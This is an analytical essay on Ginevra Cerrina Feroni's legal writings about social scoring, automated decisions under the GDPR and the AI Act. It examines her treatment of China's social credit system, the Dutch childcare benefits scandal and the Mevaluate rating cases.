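# Ginevra Cerrina Feroni on AI, data protection and constitutional rights

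## Who Cerrina Feroni is and the law she works with

Ginevra Cerrina Feroni is an Italian constitutional lawyer. She is professor of Italian and comparative constitutional law at the University of Florence and vice-president of the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), Italy's independent data protection authority. Her writings on artificial intelligence date mainly from 2022 onward and examine how people's rights are affected when algorithms are used to judge them. They deal mostly with systems that score people on their conduct or reputation, and with which law and which public authority should govern AI.

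She came to the subject from public law. Her WomenTech speaker profile, *Ginevra Cerrina Feroni*, lists two terms as vice-president of the Italian Association of Comparative Public Law, a seat on the commission of experts that the government appointed in 2013 to work on constitutional reform, and columns for several newspapers. That training shows when she analyses a platform that rates people. She moves fairly quickly from the technical rules of data protection law to what the general principles behind them require.

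Parliament elects the Garante's board, which has four members who serve a single seven-year term, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Italian Data Protection Authority*. The Chamber of Deputies and the Senate choose two each, and the members elect a president and a vice-president from among themselves, according to the Parlamento italiano website. The Chamber elected Cerrina Feroni in July 2020, and her colleagues made her vice-president. The board took office on 29 July 2020, so her term runs until July 2027. She was still vice-president on 20 October 2026, according to Help Consumatori's report of a conference in Rome that day, *Vita digitale e dati personali, il Garante Privacy incontra i consumatori*. By then the board had lost a member. In July, its president, Pasquale Stanzione, had urged Parliament to fill the seat that Guido Scorza had resigned nearly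 six months before, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy*.

### Her writings on AI

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on AI systems, in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. In 2022 and early 2023, Cerrina Feroni was writing about drafts of the Act, which changed before it was adopted.

In July 2022 she and two co-editors published *AI Anthology* (Cerrina Feroni, Fontana and Raffiotta, 2022), a collection of work on the legal, economic and social sides of AI. An editor does not necessarily agree with every chapter, so the book is weaker evidence of her own position than the texts she wrote alone.

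One of those is the preface to a 2022 book on digital ethics by F. Lazzini. Its thesis is in its title, *Il Garante per la protezione dei dati personali come Garante dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* (the data protection authority as guarantor of AI). She must have written it around May 2022, because she describes an inquiry into the rating of school pupils as a few days old, and the Garante announced that inquiry on 3 May.

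On 20 January 2023 she spoke at the launch of Lazzini's book at the Chamber of Deputies, and the online newspaper Key4biz published a reworked version of the talk on 14 February. This essay, *Intelligenza artificiale e ruolo della protezione dei dati personali* (2023), compares the draft AI Act with existing data protection law to find overlaps. Part of its conclusion repeats the preface almost word for word, so the two are better read as one argument at two stages than as separate statements that confirm each other.

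Her most developed text on AI is an essay on social scoring, which means rating people on their conduct or traits, with consequences for what they may do or obtain. It first appeared in Italian as *Intelligenza artificiale e sistemi di scoring sociale* (2023), in the law journal *Il diritto dell'informazione e dell'informatica*. The English version, *Artificial Intelligence and Social Scoring Systems*, opens with the same contrast between dystopia and reality, then discusses China, the Netherlands and Italy. It was published in April 2026 in the first issue of *Revista de Privacidad, Innovación y Tecnología*, a journal of the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD). She sits on the journal's scientific committee. The English text cites a Chinese policy plan for 2024 and 2025 and scholarship from 2025, so she clearly updated it. Its legal argument relies on the EU's data protection rules and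 leaves the AI Act aside, although the Act had been in force for more than a year and contains a ban on social scoring.

Two terms from that essay recur throughout her work. "Algocracy" is her term for a growing dependence on algorithms to make decisions about people. "Algoretics" (in Italian *algoretica*) is the study of how to build ethical limits into the design of algorithms. She wants attention to move from algocracy to algoretics.

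She has also written on the metaverse, the idea of a shared virtual world in which people meet, trade and work. In *Il metaverso tra problemi epistemologici, etici e giuridici*, which went through double-blind review at the law journal *MediaLaws*, she asks how such a world would change relations between states, platforms and people who are both citizens and users. In one section heading she plays on *Medioevo*, the Italian for Middle Ages, to ask whether the "medioeverso" would be a neo-feudal legal order, with platforms in the place of lords. Her worry here, as with scoring, is private power over people's rights.

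Cerrina Feroni spoke at a session on 5 March 2024 about what companies and public bodies would have to do to comply with the AI Act, according to *Ginevra Cerrina Feroni*, a page from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

### Dignity and control over data

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, binding since December 2009, begins with human dignity. Under Article 1, dignity is inviolable and must be respected and protected. Lawyers use the article both as a limit on what anyone may do to a person and as a guide to interpreting the other rights.

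Article 8 of the Charter gives everyone a right to the protection of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. This right is separate from the right to private life in Article 7, so data need not be secret or intimate to be protected. Personal data in a published court judgment or a public social media post is covered too. Anyone who processes such data must do so fairly and for specified purposes, with the person's consent or another legitimate basis in law. People may see the data held on them and have mistakes corrected. An independent authority must check that these rules are followed, which gives bodies like the Garante a basis in the EU's highest law that most regulators lack.

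Under Article 52, a law may restrict these rights if it leaves their essence intact and is proportionate to a genuine public aim.

The Italian Constitution of 1948 has no article on personal data, but Article 2 recognises and guarantees the inviolable rights of the person, both as an individual and in the groups where personality develops. Article 3 grants all citizens "equal social dignity" and equality before the law, and obliges the state to remove economic and social obstacles to a person's full development. In judgment 20 of 2019, on the publication of public managers' assets, the Constitutional Court linked the confidentiality of personal data to Article 2 and to the articles on the home and correspondence.

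A lawyer could apply Article 3 to scoring because a system that sorts people into more and less trustworthy gives them unequal social standing, and may do so without breaking any ordinary rule on discrimination. In the scoring essay, Cerrina Feroni discusses dignity in general rather than article by article, and refers readers to a 2024 book by E. di Carpegna Brivio that builds on the phrase "equal social dignity".

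Cerrina Feroni holds that people should keep control over the data that others process about them, and she calls their right to this control informational self-determination. The term gained its legal standing on 15 December 1983, when Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a planned national census. The German constitution had no article on data, so the court combined its guarantees of human dignity and free personal development to derive a right of individuals to decide, in principle, how their own data is disclosed and used.

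Much later argument about algorithms repeats the court's reasoning. Computers can store unlimited data and recall it in seconds. They can also combine separate collections into a partial or nearly complete picture of someone's personality, and the person has no adequate way to check whether the picture is right or who uses it. People who cannot tell what others know about them may change their behaviour, for example by staying away from a meeting or protest because someone could record it. This harms democracy as well as the individual. The court also concluded that no item of data is trivial in itself, because its significance depends on what it can be combined with.

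A clear and proportionate statute can restrict the right for an overriding public interest. The court allowed the census itself to go ahead, but struck down, among other things, the rule that let local authorities use census returns to correct their population registers.

### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, turns these principles into duties. Most of them fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. The data subject is the person the data are about. A controller needs one of six legal bases to process personal data, such as consent, a contract or a task in the public interest. It must also collect no more data than its purpose requires, keep them accurate, delete them once they are no longer needed and tell people how it uses their data.

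Cerrina Feroni relies most on Article 22, which gives data subjects a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. This includes decisions based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person. Following the guidelines of the European data protection authorities, she explains that a decision is solely automated when no human with the authority or competence to change the result takes part, so it is still solely automated if a clerk signs whatever the screen shows. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement as examples of serious non-legal effects.

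Under the same guidelines, Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if the data subject never invokes it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the data subject's explicit consent. A controller cannot claim necessity if it could achieve its aim by less intrusive means. If a decision relies on the contract or consent exception, people can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome. If it relies on EU or national law, that law must provide suitable safeguards. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. Articles 13 and 15 also require controllers to give people meaningful information about the logic of the process and its likely consequences for them.

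Article 25 concerns the stage before any decision. It requires data protection by design, which means the controller must build in technical and organisational measures that put the principles into effect, both when it chooses its tools and while it uses them. By default, the system should process only the data that each purpose needs. Cerrina Feroni thinks highly of this article and calls it almost constitutional in character. Its weakness is that it binds controllers but not the firms that develop the software, which are only encouraged in the preamble to do the same.

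Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The controller has to describe the processing, justify it as necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and say how it will reduce them. The duty always applies to systematic and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, which covers most of the scoring systems she discusses. If a high risk remains after these precautions, the controller must consult the authority before starting the processing.

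### The tiers of the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts uses of AI by the danger they pose and sets duties for each level.

The Act forbids the practices at the top, and these bans have applied since 2 February 2025. One ban covers AI systems that score people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. The Commission's first draft applied the ban to public authorities, and Cerrina Feroni noted in her 2023 essay that the member states' version extended it to private actors. The final text kept the extension. Another ban covers the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases.

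The next category is high-risk systems. Some are safety components of products such as medical devices. Others are used in areas that the Act lists, including education, employment, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. A provider can sometimes exempt a system in a listed area by showing that it poses no significant risk, but one that profiles people always counts as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and documentation, and design the system so that humans can oversee it. Under the Act as adopted, most of these duties start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them.

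Below that level, the Act mainly requires openness. For instance, people should know when they are talking to a chatbot or when a realistic video is artificial. Most other software, such as spam filters, has hardly any new duties. General-purpose models, which can be used for many purposes, have separate rules.

### Her own view and the board's decisions

Cerrina Feroni often writes about cases that her own authority, the Garante, decided, so it is easy to confuse the board's rulings with her opinions. The form of the text usually shows which is which. A Garante decision has a number and a date, is addressed to a particular controller, and can impose orders or fines. The controller can challenge it in court. The published text names the members who took part and the rapporteur who presented the case, but not how each member voted. An essay or a talk is not legally binding. One member's articles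 also cannot represent all of the board's work, which included 807 collegial decisions in 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor.

The preface to Lazzini's book covers Garante cases from 2013 to 2022, and the earlier ones predate Cerrina Feroni's election to the board. The opinion on the *Redditometro*, a tool that tax inspectors used to estimate a person's real income, dates from 2013. The decision against Mevaluate, a platform for rating people's reputations and the main Italian case in her scoring essay, dates from November 2016, almost four years before her election. She was on the board when it fined the delivery company Deliveroo €2.5 million in July 2021 over its handling of the data of about 8,000 riders, and when it fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022.

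Some passages mix the two voices. Towards the end of the preface, Cerrina Feroni writes in the first person plural about the experience the Garante has gained, and says that no other body, not even a new one, could match its knowledge of the field. This is a signed opinion from an officer of the body that would gain the powers in question, though it sounds like an institutional position.

Her summaries of decisions also need checking against the decisions. In the Key4biz essay, Cerrina Feroni writes that the Garante prohibited advertising screens that read the faces of passers-by to estimate their age, sex and attention. But in her footnote she cites a December 2017 decision on screens in a railway station and reports that the Garante found the processing lawful, provided the operator met conditions on information, consent and security.

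## China, the Netherlands and the United States in her comparison

The first half of the social scoring essay covers foreign systems, which Cerrina Feroni knows from other people's research rather than from cases at the Garante. She opens with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which people rate each other on a five-point scale, and a low score can keep someone off public transport or out of a better neighbourhood. She worries that people will fail to notice such systems because they are getting used to them. She then discusses China, which she considers the most developed case, and the Netherlands, her most striking European example, and mentions the United States only in passing.

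### China's Social Credit System

The Chinese government published its plan for a Social Credit System in June 2014. The plan ran to 2020 and covered government, commerce, society and the courts. Cerrina Feroni describes a moral aim, to punish deviance and reward honesty, and an economic one, which she thinks is perhaps more neglected. The government wants to reduce fraud and counterfeiting and make it easier to tell who in the market is financially reliable. The system therefore covers companies too. A firm with a high score is meant to get better loans, lower taxes and more chances to invest, while a firm with a low score is meant to face the opposite and find it harder to join publicly funded projects.

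She lists three factors for individuals. The first is whether they pay their bills on time, which the credit scoring companies Schufa in Germany and FICO in the United States also check. The second is how well they can fulfil their contracts. In her example, a person with substantial savings scores higher than one who struggles to reach the end of the month, so this factor seems to penalise people for being poor even if they have honoured every contract. The third, which troubles her most, is social behaviour in a very wide sense: purchases on Alibaba, payments with Alipay, contacts on WeChat, searches on Baidu and the places where a person's phone has been. Someone who buys nappies is probably a parent and so counts as responsible, while someone who spends heavily on online games counts as lazy.

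It is harder to tell which penalties are already in use, because she describes some of them in two ways. Early in the essay, she writes that the system has already refused domestic flights to nine million people with low scores, and that the authorities use it to keep children out of certain schools and to bar people from hotel rooms and credit cards. In her later list of effects, she presents the school ban, slower internet and exclusion from prestigious jobs as things that could happen. She uses the present tense there only for the flight bans and a prototype blacklist.

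Her most specific examples of rewards come from Sesame Credit, a scoring scheme run by Ant Financial, part of the Alibaba group. People with 600 points could borrow up to 5,000 yuan. She also mentions rentals without a deposit, less paperwork for travel visas and the use of scores as a status symbol on dating apps. In her view, such rewards suit the state because people correct their own behaviour without officials having to intervene.

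She also writes, citing a 2017 Human Rights Watch article, that a person's score depends partly on the people closest to them, so someone who breaks the law lowers the scores of their partner and other contacts. Brehm and Loubere (2018) similarly reported that the pilots of that period used online consumer behaviour and the scores of others in a person's network. They added that the government's proposals gave little detail on how it would calculate scores. This supports her claim for some early pilots, but it doesn't show that the claim holds across China in 2026.

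She also contradicts herself. She defines China's social credit system as one that assigns each citizen a score, but a page later she writes that no comprehensive system covers the whole nation, only experiments in particular places and sectors. Other descriptions of the system's extent also seem to conflict. Swissinfo, the international news service of Swiss public broadcasting, reports that China has now implemented social credit nationwide, backed by more than 50 laws. According to the Independent Media Institute's *Alongside China's, Which Social Credit Systems Are Developing* (2025), the system is the most advanced in the world but not yet complete.

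Both can be right if the legal framework is national and the point scores are mostly local. *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China* (Chen and Grossklags, 2025) supports this reading by describing cities as pivotal in the system's development. The best-known local scheme is in Rongcheng, which by 2013 had given about 700,000 residents a starting score of 1,000 points, according to the Independent Media Institute. Residents gained points by giving blood or volunteering, and could earn benefits such as free medical checkups. They lost points for offences such as tax evasion, and could lose government benefits as a result.

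A second difficulty is that she does not distinguish between public and private schemes. ChinaTalk, a Dutch website, does. Sesame Credit offered perks but no punishments, and mainly showed how financially strong its users were. The government's systems impose limited punishments, which can follow from a specific breach. For example, people who do not pay their court fines are no longer allowed to travel first class.

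Most of the data Cerrina Feroni lists under social behaviour come from commercial platforms. By attaching the state's penalties to them, she describes a more complete system than either the state or the companies seem to have built. A flight ban also does not require a score, because a list of people who have disobeyed a court is enough. The nine million refusals therefore show that the state restricts travel on a large scale, but not that it has scored the whole population. Her example of the Honest Shanghai app is closer to what she has in mind, since it uses facial recognition to search government archives and classify the user.

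Her objection to scoring people holds even without a single national score, because a city that takes points off its residents raises the same problem. Her comparison depends more on a national score, because she uses China as the extreme case. A patchwork of blacklists, city schemes and commercial scores is closer to European practice than a state that grades every citizen.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

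The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. In the *toeslagenaffaire* (benefits affair), its benefits department unlawfully demanded repayment from about 35,000 parents, by Cerrina Feroni's count. Prime Minister Mark Rutte resigned over the affair in January 2021.

After the Dutch press reported benefit fraud by people living in other EU countries, some of them Bulgarian families, the government wanted to find fraud faster and recover the money. The benefits department used machine learning to process parents' forms and choose which recipients to check.

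In her account, the department gave the risk model historical data that included known cases of fraud. The model identified characteristics common in those cases, gave each a weight, and used the weights to estimate the risk that a current recipient was committing fraud. It updated the weights as officials added more data. She says the problem was that officials had been singling out foreigners by hand, and these choices entered the data as if they were facts about who commits fraud.

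Checking one group more often than another distorts a model trained on the results. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 Dutch parents and 20 in every 1,000 foreign parents have broken the rules. If officials check a tenth of the Dutch parents and half of the foreign ones, they will find about two cases per 1,000 Dutch parents and ten per 1,000 foreign parents. A model trained on those files will rate foreign parents as five times as risky, although both groups break the rules at the same rate. If the department then uses the model to decide whom to check, it will again check more foreign parents, and the new files will appear to confirm the model's ratings.

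According to Cerrina Feroni, the Dutch data protection authority demonstrated the bias with what she calls a "twin test". It created two fictitious profiles that were identical except that only one had Dutch nationality. The model assigned a higher risk of fraud to the profile without Dutch nationality, so nationality must have caused the difference.

The test has limits that she does not discuss. It shows that nationality affected the result, but she does not report by how much, or how many real parents came under suspicion because of it. The test would also miss indirect discrimination. A model that ignored nationality but gave weight to a low income or a particular neighbourhood could pass and still pick out mostly foreign families. Her sourcing is also weak. For the finding, she cites a May 2019 item whose title is about a promise not to punish tax officials, whereas the title of a July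 2020 publication she cites elsewhere describes the administration's methods as unlawful and discriminatory.

The risk model helped to determine which parents officials checked. The consequences for those parents depended largely on Article 26 of the Dutch law on income-related benefits, which did not oblige the administration to apply the principle of proportionality, under which a penalty should fit the seriousness of the mistake. Whether a parent had lied, forgotten a signature or filled in a box wrongly, the department stopped the allowance and demanded all of it back. Parents could not defer payment, and the department often added a surcharge. The country's highest administrative court upheld this approach several times.

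Her figure for the cost is less reliable than her account of the law. She writes in the main text that the affair cost the public finances about €500 million, and concludes that the whole operation was uneconomic. Her footnote, however, lists about €10 million in lost net revenue and a €500 million fund to compensate victims. The size of that fund is little evidence of whether the checks themselves recovered more than they cost. The footnote's source also dates from July 2020, and the cost of redress has since risen to several billion euros. She gives no source for the figure of 35,000 parents.

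### Her lessons, and what caused the harm

Cerrina Feroni draws three lessons from the affair. One is that a state should not automate a flawed process, because automation will amplify the flaw. The department had wanted to clear a backlog in recovering allowances but ended up with a larger backlog and more appeals. This is probably her strongest point, since it explains how a rule about paperwork could ruin so many families.

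She also argues that states must adopt legal and technical safeguards before they use machine learning. The data must accurately represent the people to whom the system will apply, and the weights should be as free as possible from assumptions about minorities or poorer people. She adds that experts had warned of bias well before the scandal. But she places the systematic adoption of these tools around the financial crisis of 2008 to 2011, and the works she cites for the warnings date from 2016 to 2020, so they do not show that anyone had warned the Dutch administration when it started using them.

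The remaining lesson is that humans must stay in control. She points out that austerity after the financial crisis cut the staff of tax administrations across the EU, which probably left fewer officials to review complaints. In the Dutch case, she writes, the department stopped paying benefits to suspected fraudsters, and no official assessed the decision, even afterwards.

More officials would have helped some of these parents, especially those whom the model had wrongly marked as suspects. They would have done less for a parent who really had forgotten a signature, because an official who applied Article 26 as the department and the courts then understood it would have confirmed the debt. Officials could also discriminate without a model. In one episode she recounts, department officials suspected about 100 parents of Ghanaian origin at a single childcare institution and responded by investigating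 all 6,047 parents of Ghanaian origin in the country.

She does not estimate how much of the harm came from the algorithm, and her wording sometimes puts too much of the blame on it. For example, she writes that its use "obliged" full repayment, although by her own account the statute required it.

Under the same law but without the model, officials would still have demanded the full allowance back from any parent whose form contained an error, though they might have caught fewer parents. With the model but without the harsh rule, foreign parents would still have faced more checks and some would have lost benefits unfairly, but a small error would have led to a small correction. The law therefore seems to explain most of the severity, while the model and the officials who fed it explain more about which parents suffered and how many.

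Blokker (2026), in *Governance algoritmica, lo scandalo degli assegni per l'infanzia nei Paesi Bassi*, places the scandal in the context of a wider mismatch between rapid technological change and existing law and human rights guarantees. That describes the risk model fairly well but Article 26 less well, since Article 26 would have been just as disproportionate if officials had worked with paper files.

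### What she writes about the United States

The scoring essay has no section on the United States. Cerrina Feroni mentions FICO, a private credit score, only to show that part of the Chinese system has a familiar counterpart. She also writes that life insurers in New York may use information from social networks in decisions about their clients. She gives no source for this and does not explain what limits the insurers face or how often they use such information.

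Her other American examples are Airbnb and Uber, which operate worldwide and, she notes, score both service providers and customers. She also cites car insurers, which install black boxes and can raise a driver's premium for bad driving, and programs that let restaurant owners list people they will not admit because of past bad behaviour. Her point, which is not specific to American law, is that private businesses everywhere now collect information about behaviour and use it to decide how to treat people.

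In her 2022 preface, Cerrina Feroni presents the United States mainly through Clearview AI, an American company that the Garante fined. Clearview had a database of more than 10 billion images of faces taken from public websites and sold a search service based on them. She also mentions a university that monitored remote exams with AI and failed to tell students properly that their data might go to the United States. Both complaints concern particular breaches of European law. Neither the scoring essay nor her two earlier texts on AI regulation develops the contrast that writers on technology policy often draw between a European model based on rights and an American one led by the market.

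Cerrina Feroni describes what Europe is trying to do, but not what the United States is trying to do. In the preface, she hopes for a European "ecosystem of trust" in which data protection is a founding value and companies can still profit from the growth in data. In her 2023 Key4biz essay, she writes that the draft AI Act is an attempt to redraw the limits of what is technically possible according to what is legally and ethically acceptable. She also admits that Europe had long been "light" on the subject and had relied on non-binding principles.

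### Whether Europe differs in kind

Cerrina Feroni contrasts Europe and China partly on cultural grounds. In the scoring essay, she writes that values of collective interest strongly influence the code of China's scoring algorithms, and she cites research on the weight Chinese civilisation gives to social norms alongside law. She adds that countries disagreed during the Covid-19 pandemic about whether to track infected and unvaccinated people, and she attributes these differences first to culture and only then to politics or law.

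The stronger part of her case is legal. European law starts from the dignity of the person, and she holds that a human being is not a company name, a commercial asset or a service. In a footnote, she quotes Antonello Soro, then president of the Garante, who argued in 2015 that the European legal order forbids rating any person unless there is a public interest in doing so. On this view, a European authority that scores residents breaks the principles of its own legal system, whereas a Chinese city that does so is carrying out official policy. Adam Knight, a China specialist at Leiden University, similarly told Swissinfo that the EU's ban on social scoring is a clear statement that the practice is incompatible with European values.

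The obvious objection is that her main European example shows a democracy doing much the same thing. The Dutch administration used data to sort people into more and less trustworthy, and those it classed as less trustworthy lost money they depended on. Soro's exception for the public interest doesn't help much, because a government can always say it is fighting fraud. Knight himself warns of "automated discrimination", which fairly describes what the twin test found.

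Scoring in Europe is also not limited to one scandal. García Majado (2025), in *Social Scoring Systems in the European Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, points out that public examinations, competitions for grants and points-based driving licences are all scoring systems, which can make decisions more efficient and sometimes more objective. *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* adds checking credit, monitoring employees' productivity and detecting benefit fraud and terrorist risks. The AI Act classes these uses as high-risk and allows them under conditions.

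This last point gives her a possible defence, although she does not use it. The Dutch model estimated one risk, for one benefit, whereas the Chinese plan aims to assess a person's general trustworthiness and attaches consequences in unrelated parts of life. If that difference matters, the Netherlands was not doing the same thing as China, and she should not introduce the Dutch affair as a case of social credit.

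She concedes most of the objection. She writes that China is the most extreme case but only one part of a broader phenomenon, and that governments have already used social scoring in Europe. She also expects that what happened in the Netherlands may happen again in other EU countries. The editors of the AEPD journal read her the same way and present the Chinese, Dutch and Italian cases together as examples of how classification can become a tool of surveillance. She still maintains her claim about standards, writing that an uncontrolled system like the Dutch one is "completely antithetical" to the aims of the EU's own projects.

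A standard of that kind has little effect unless someone enforces it. Her essay contains evidence for this that she doesn't fully use, because she never directly compares what happened in China and the Netherlands. In China, she writes, neither court victories nor errors that the authorities admitted have changed how the system works. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority and the government's auditors exposed what the tax administration had done, parliament held an inquiry, and the prime minister resigned. The Dutch courts complicate this contrast, because the highest administrative court had repeatedly accepted the rule that did the most damage.

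## Dignity, consent and decisions made by algorithms

Cerrina Feroni objects to scoring people because she thinks it offends their dignity, but the main court rulings she cites are about consent. If the only problem is that people did not validly consent, a company can solve it by explaining its algorithm better, but their agreement hardly helps if rating their reputation offends their dignity. Her main Italian case began in 2016 with both objections, and by 2023 the courts were discussing little except consent.

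### From reputation to dignity

In the scoring essay, Cerrina Feroni starts from the idea that reputation belongs to a person's whole personality, so measuring it requires combining many kinds of personal data, some of them sensitive. Reputation is also how a person appears to others, which ties it closely to dignity. In her view, a company that turns reputation into a score treats a person like a commercial asset, which a person must never become. She concludes that a purely economic interest must give way to the rights that express dignity, but only "when certain conditions occur".

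Cerrina Feroni takes the link between reputation and dignity almost word for word from the Garante's decision against the rating platform Mevaluate, and repeats it as her own view. Garante Privacy's *Piattaforma web per l'elaborazione di profili reputazionali* (2016) records that the board that made the decision consisted of Antonello Soro and three colleagues. Her essay therefore shows that she agrees with them, but it does not independently support their reasoning.

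She also worries that third-party reviews may be fake or defamatory, that search engines spread them, and that the company chooses the criteria. These are good reasons to distrust an unreliable score, but they don't apply to an accurate one. Her only objection to an accurate score is the argument from dignity.

The last step of that argument has the weakest support. She cites the EU Court of Justice's 2005 judgment in *Kranemann* for the claim that economic interests give way to dignity. That case concerned a German trainee lawyer who wanted his travel costs refunded for a placement in London. The court held that a state cannot restrict the free movement of workers for purely economic reasons, and dignity was not at issue. The 2014 *Google Spain* judgment would have supported her claim better, because there the court held that a person's rights to privacy and data protection generally override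 a search engine's economic interest in showing results about them. She alludes to that ruling a little earlier, but only as the origin of the right to be forgotten.

A critic could also reply that people have always measured each other's reputations, through references, exam grades and criminal record checks. Her best answer is in a later passage on profiling, where she warns that a data controller creates new data about people and may reduce them to a category they do not recognise themselves in. Unlike a reference, which a former employer writes for one job, a general rating affects a person in dealings unrelated to the facts behind it.

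### The Mevaluate case

Mevaluate rated companies as well as individuals. An individual's rating had three letters, for criminal, tax and civil matters, and two numbers, one for education and one for work and civic engagement. The best possible rating was A-A-A-100-100 and the worst was Z-Z-Z-0-0 (Galli, *Rating reputazionale e diritto alla spiegazione*, 2023). Members uploaded documents such as criminal record certificates and references, consultants checked them, and an algorithm calculated the rating. Members could also create "counter-profiles" of other people, including people who had never joined. Cerrina Feroni writes in her Key4biz essay that the system scraped its data from the web, but that does not match this procedure.

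Mevaluate itself had asked the Garante in 2015 whether it needed authorisation. In November 2016 the Garante banned the processing. It objected that Italian law provided for ratings of businesses but not of individuals, and that people had not consented freely. It also found that the platform collected too much data, did not justify how long it kept them and did not protect them well enough.

Mevaluate challenged the ban, and in April 2018 the Tribunale di Roma (2018) annulled most of it. The judge accepted that rating individuals affects their dignity and personal identity, and so calls for closer scrutiny than rating companies. But she held that private parties may set up systems for accrediting one another, even if no statute provides for them, and that members had consented by joining and uploading their documents. She upheld the ban only for data about non-members, who had not consented.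 Cerrina Feroni overstates what was left of the ban when she writes that the court also confirmed the Garante's view on the other issues it had raised.

The judge was less convincing on whether members had a real choice. Businesses could make a contract, including an employment contract, conditional on joining Mevaluate, and an applicant who has to accept a rating to be hired is hardly free to refuse it. She thought the condition did not affect consent to the rating because it belonged to a separate contract, although she accepted that it might be unlawful for employees in routine jobs.

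The Garante appealed to Italy's highest civil court, the Corte di Cassazione (2021), which ruled in its favour in May 2021. The court held that consent is valid only if people give it freely and specifically for clearly identified processing. Members of a rating platform therefore cannot validly consent if they cannot know the algorithm's "executive scheme" (roughly, the procedure it follows) and the elements it takes into account. The Rome judge had left the market to judge the quality of the ratings. The Cassazione considered this irrelevant, because the processing was lawful only if the consent was valid.

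The Corte di Cassazione did not mention dignity in its reasoning. It did not rule on the grounds of appeal about contract clauses and penalties, and sent the case back to Rome for a new decision. In her essay, Cerrina Feroni presents the judgment as the final ruling on consent, but the litigation continued.

In June 2022 the Rome court found that Mevaluate's explanation was still inadequate. Members could learn whether one factor counted for more than another, but not how the system reached a result. Mevaluate appealed, and in October 2023 the Court of Cassation upheld its appeal in order 28358/2023. According to QuotidianoPiù (2023), the court held that applicants must receive a detailed and unambiguous description of the procedure, but that the company need not show them the mathematics. It also rejected the demand for each factor's "specific weight", reasoning that this is a scientific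 term for the relation between a material's weight and its volume.

Commentators disagree about what happened to the ban. Rapisarda (2023) writes in *Autodeterminazione informativa e trattamento algoritmico dei dati personali* that the court decided the merits and annulled the Garante's decision, and Galli also calls the ruling definitive. QuotidianoPiù, however, reports that the court sent the case back again. On either account Mevaluate won the appeal, so the 2021 ruling supports Cerrina Feroni much less than her essay suggests. She cites Galli's commentary on the 2023 order but doesn't mention the order itself.

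Galli thinks the court's own definition should have led it to reject the appeal. Mevaluate told members that recent facts counted for more than old ones, but did not say whether it measured time in days, months or years. It also ranked civil defaults by gravity without defining gravity. In an example Galli invented, the system gives offences against the person a value of 10 and a weight of 5, gives offences against public morals a value of 5 and a weight of 10, and multiplies value by weight. Both categories come to 50, so an aggravated assault damages the rating no more than an act of public indecency. A member who knows only which category has the higher value could not foresee this result.

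The 2023 order also shows that the consent approach takes little account of dignity. The judges said that one might disagree with the system's logic or some of its criteria, but that this was irrelevant to whether the user had validly consented. For Cerrina Feroni, the main problem is the criteria and the decision to rate people at all. The court also did not examine whether members consented freely. Mevaluate had contested the Rome court's findings on that point too, including one about a penalty that members could face for withdrawing consent to a negative profile, but the judges considered it unnecessary to decide.

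### School pupils, sick notes and riders

The Garante returned to reputational rating in May 2022, when it questioned Crop News, an association in the Mevaluate group. Crop News was trying out the rating on pupils in a project called Virtute 4 Students, and at least one school had joined. It told the Garante that it wanted pupils to build a real reputation that matched their digital one. Crop News would use people's fear of appearing in its online newspaper to encourage lawful behaviour. Cerrina Feroni describes this as moral "blackmail".

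The Garante found the project unlawful and issued a reprimand. It found that Crop News had breached Article 22 and lacked a sufficient legal basis. It also found that the rating could cause unreasonable discrimination, that nobody could determine in advance how much data it would use, and that publication in a newspaper was incompatible with limits on storage. A clearer description of the algorithm would not have fixed these problems. This decision supports her argument better than the 2021 ruling does, because a controller must process data fairly and keep them to a minimum even if everyone has consented.

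Her other two cases concern work. INPS, Italy's social security institute, used data-mining software to score the credibility of medical certificates from workers on sick leave, and the Garante fined it. Cerrina Feroni mentions this only in passing, but it shows that a score can harm people without describing their whole personality. A worker whose certificate scores badly comes under suspicion because of a single document about one illness. The ordinary rules on profiling fit such a case better than the argument from reputation does.

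Deliveroo's system recorded each rider's position every 12 seconds and kept all routes for six months. It also flagged deviations of a few minutes from the estimated times for collecting and delivering food. Algorithms used these data, among others, to assign orders and manage shift bookings. In her preface, Cerrina Feroni calls the 2021 fine one of the first cases of "evident" discrimination by an algorithm. By her own account, though, the Garante acted because the algorithms were not transparent and created a risk of discrimination. Those grounds do not amount to a finding that particular riders had lost work unfairly.

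### How far Article 22 reaches

Cerrina Feroni treats Article 22 as a general ban with three exceptions. She reads the exceptions for contracts and explicit consent narrowly. Consent, for example, requires an express statement, so a controller cannot infer it from someone's behaviour. The third exception, for decisions authorised by law, is wider. She notes that states may use it to detect fraud and tax evasion, which was also the declared aim of the Dutch benefits checks. Under this exception, protection depends on the safeguards in the authorising law.

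For public bodies she adds three principles that Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, set out in judgment 8472/2019:

- Knowability means that people have a right to know that an automated process concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic.
- Under non-exclusivity, a decision that seriously affects someone must not rest on the algorithm alone.
- Non-discrimination requires the controller to use suitable statistical methods, correct the factors that make data inaccurate and keep the risk of error low.

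These principles suit her purpose because none of them depends on consent. Consent to a tax office's decisions would mean little, since a citizen usually cannot choose another office. But non-exclusivity requires only that a human take part, so a public body could formally comply with an official who rarely disagrees with the machine.

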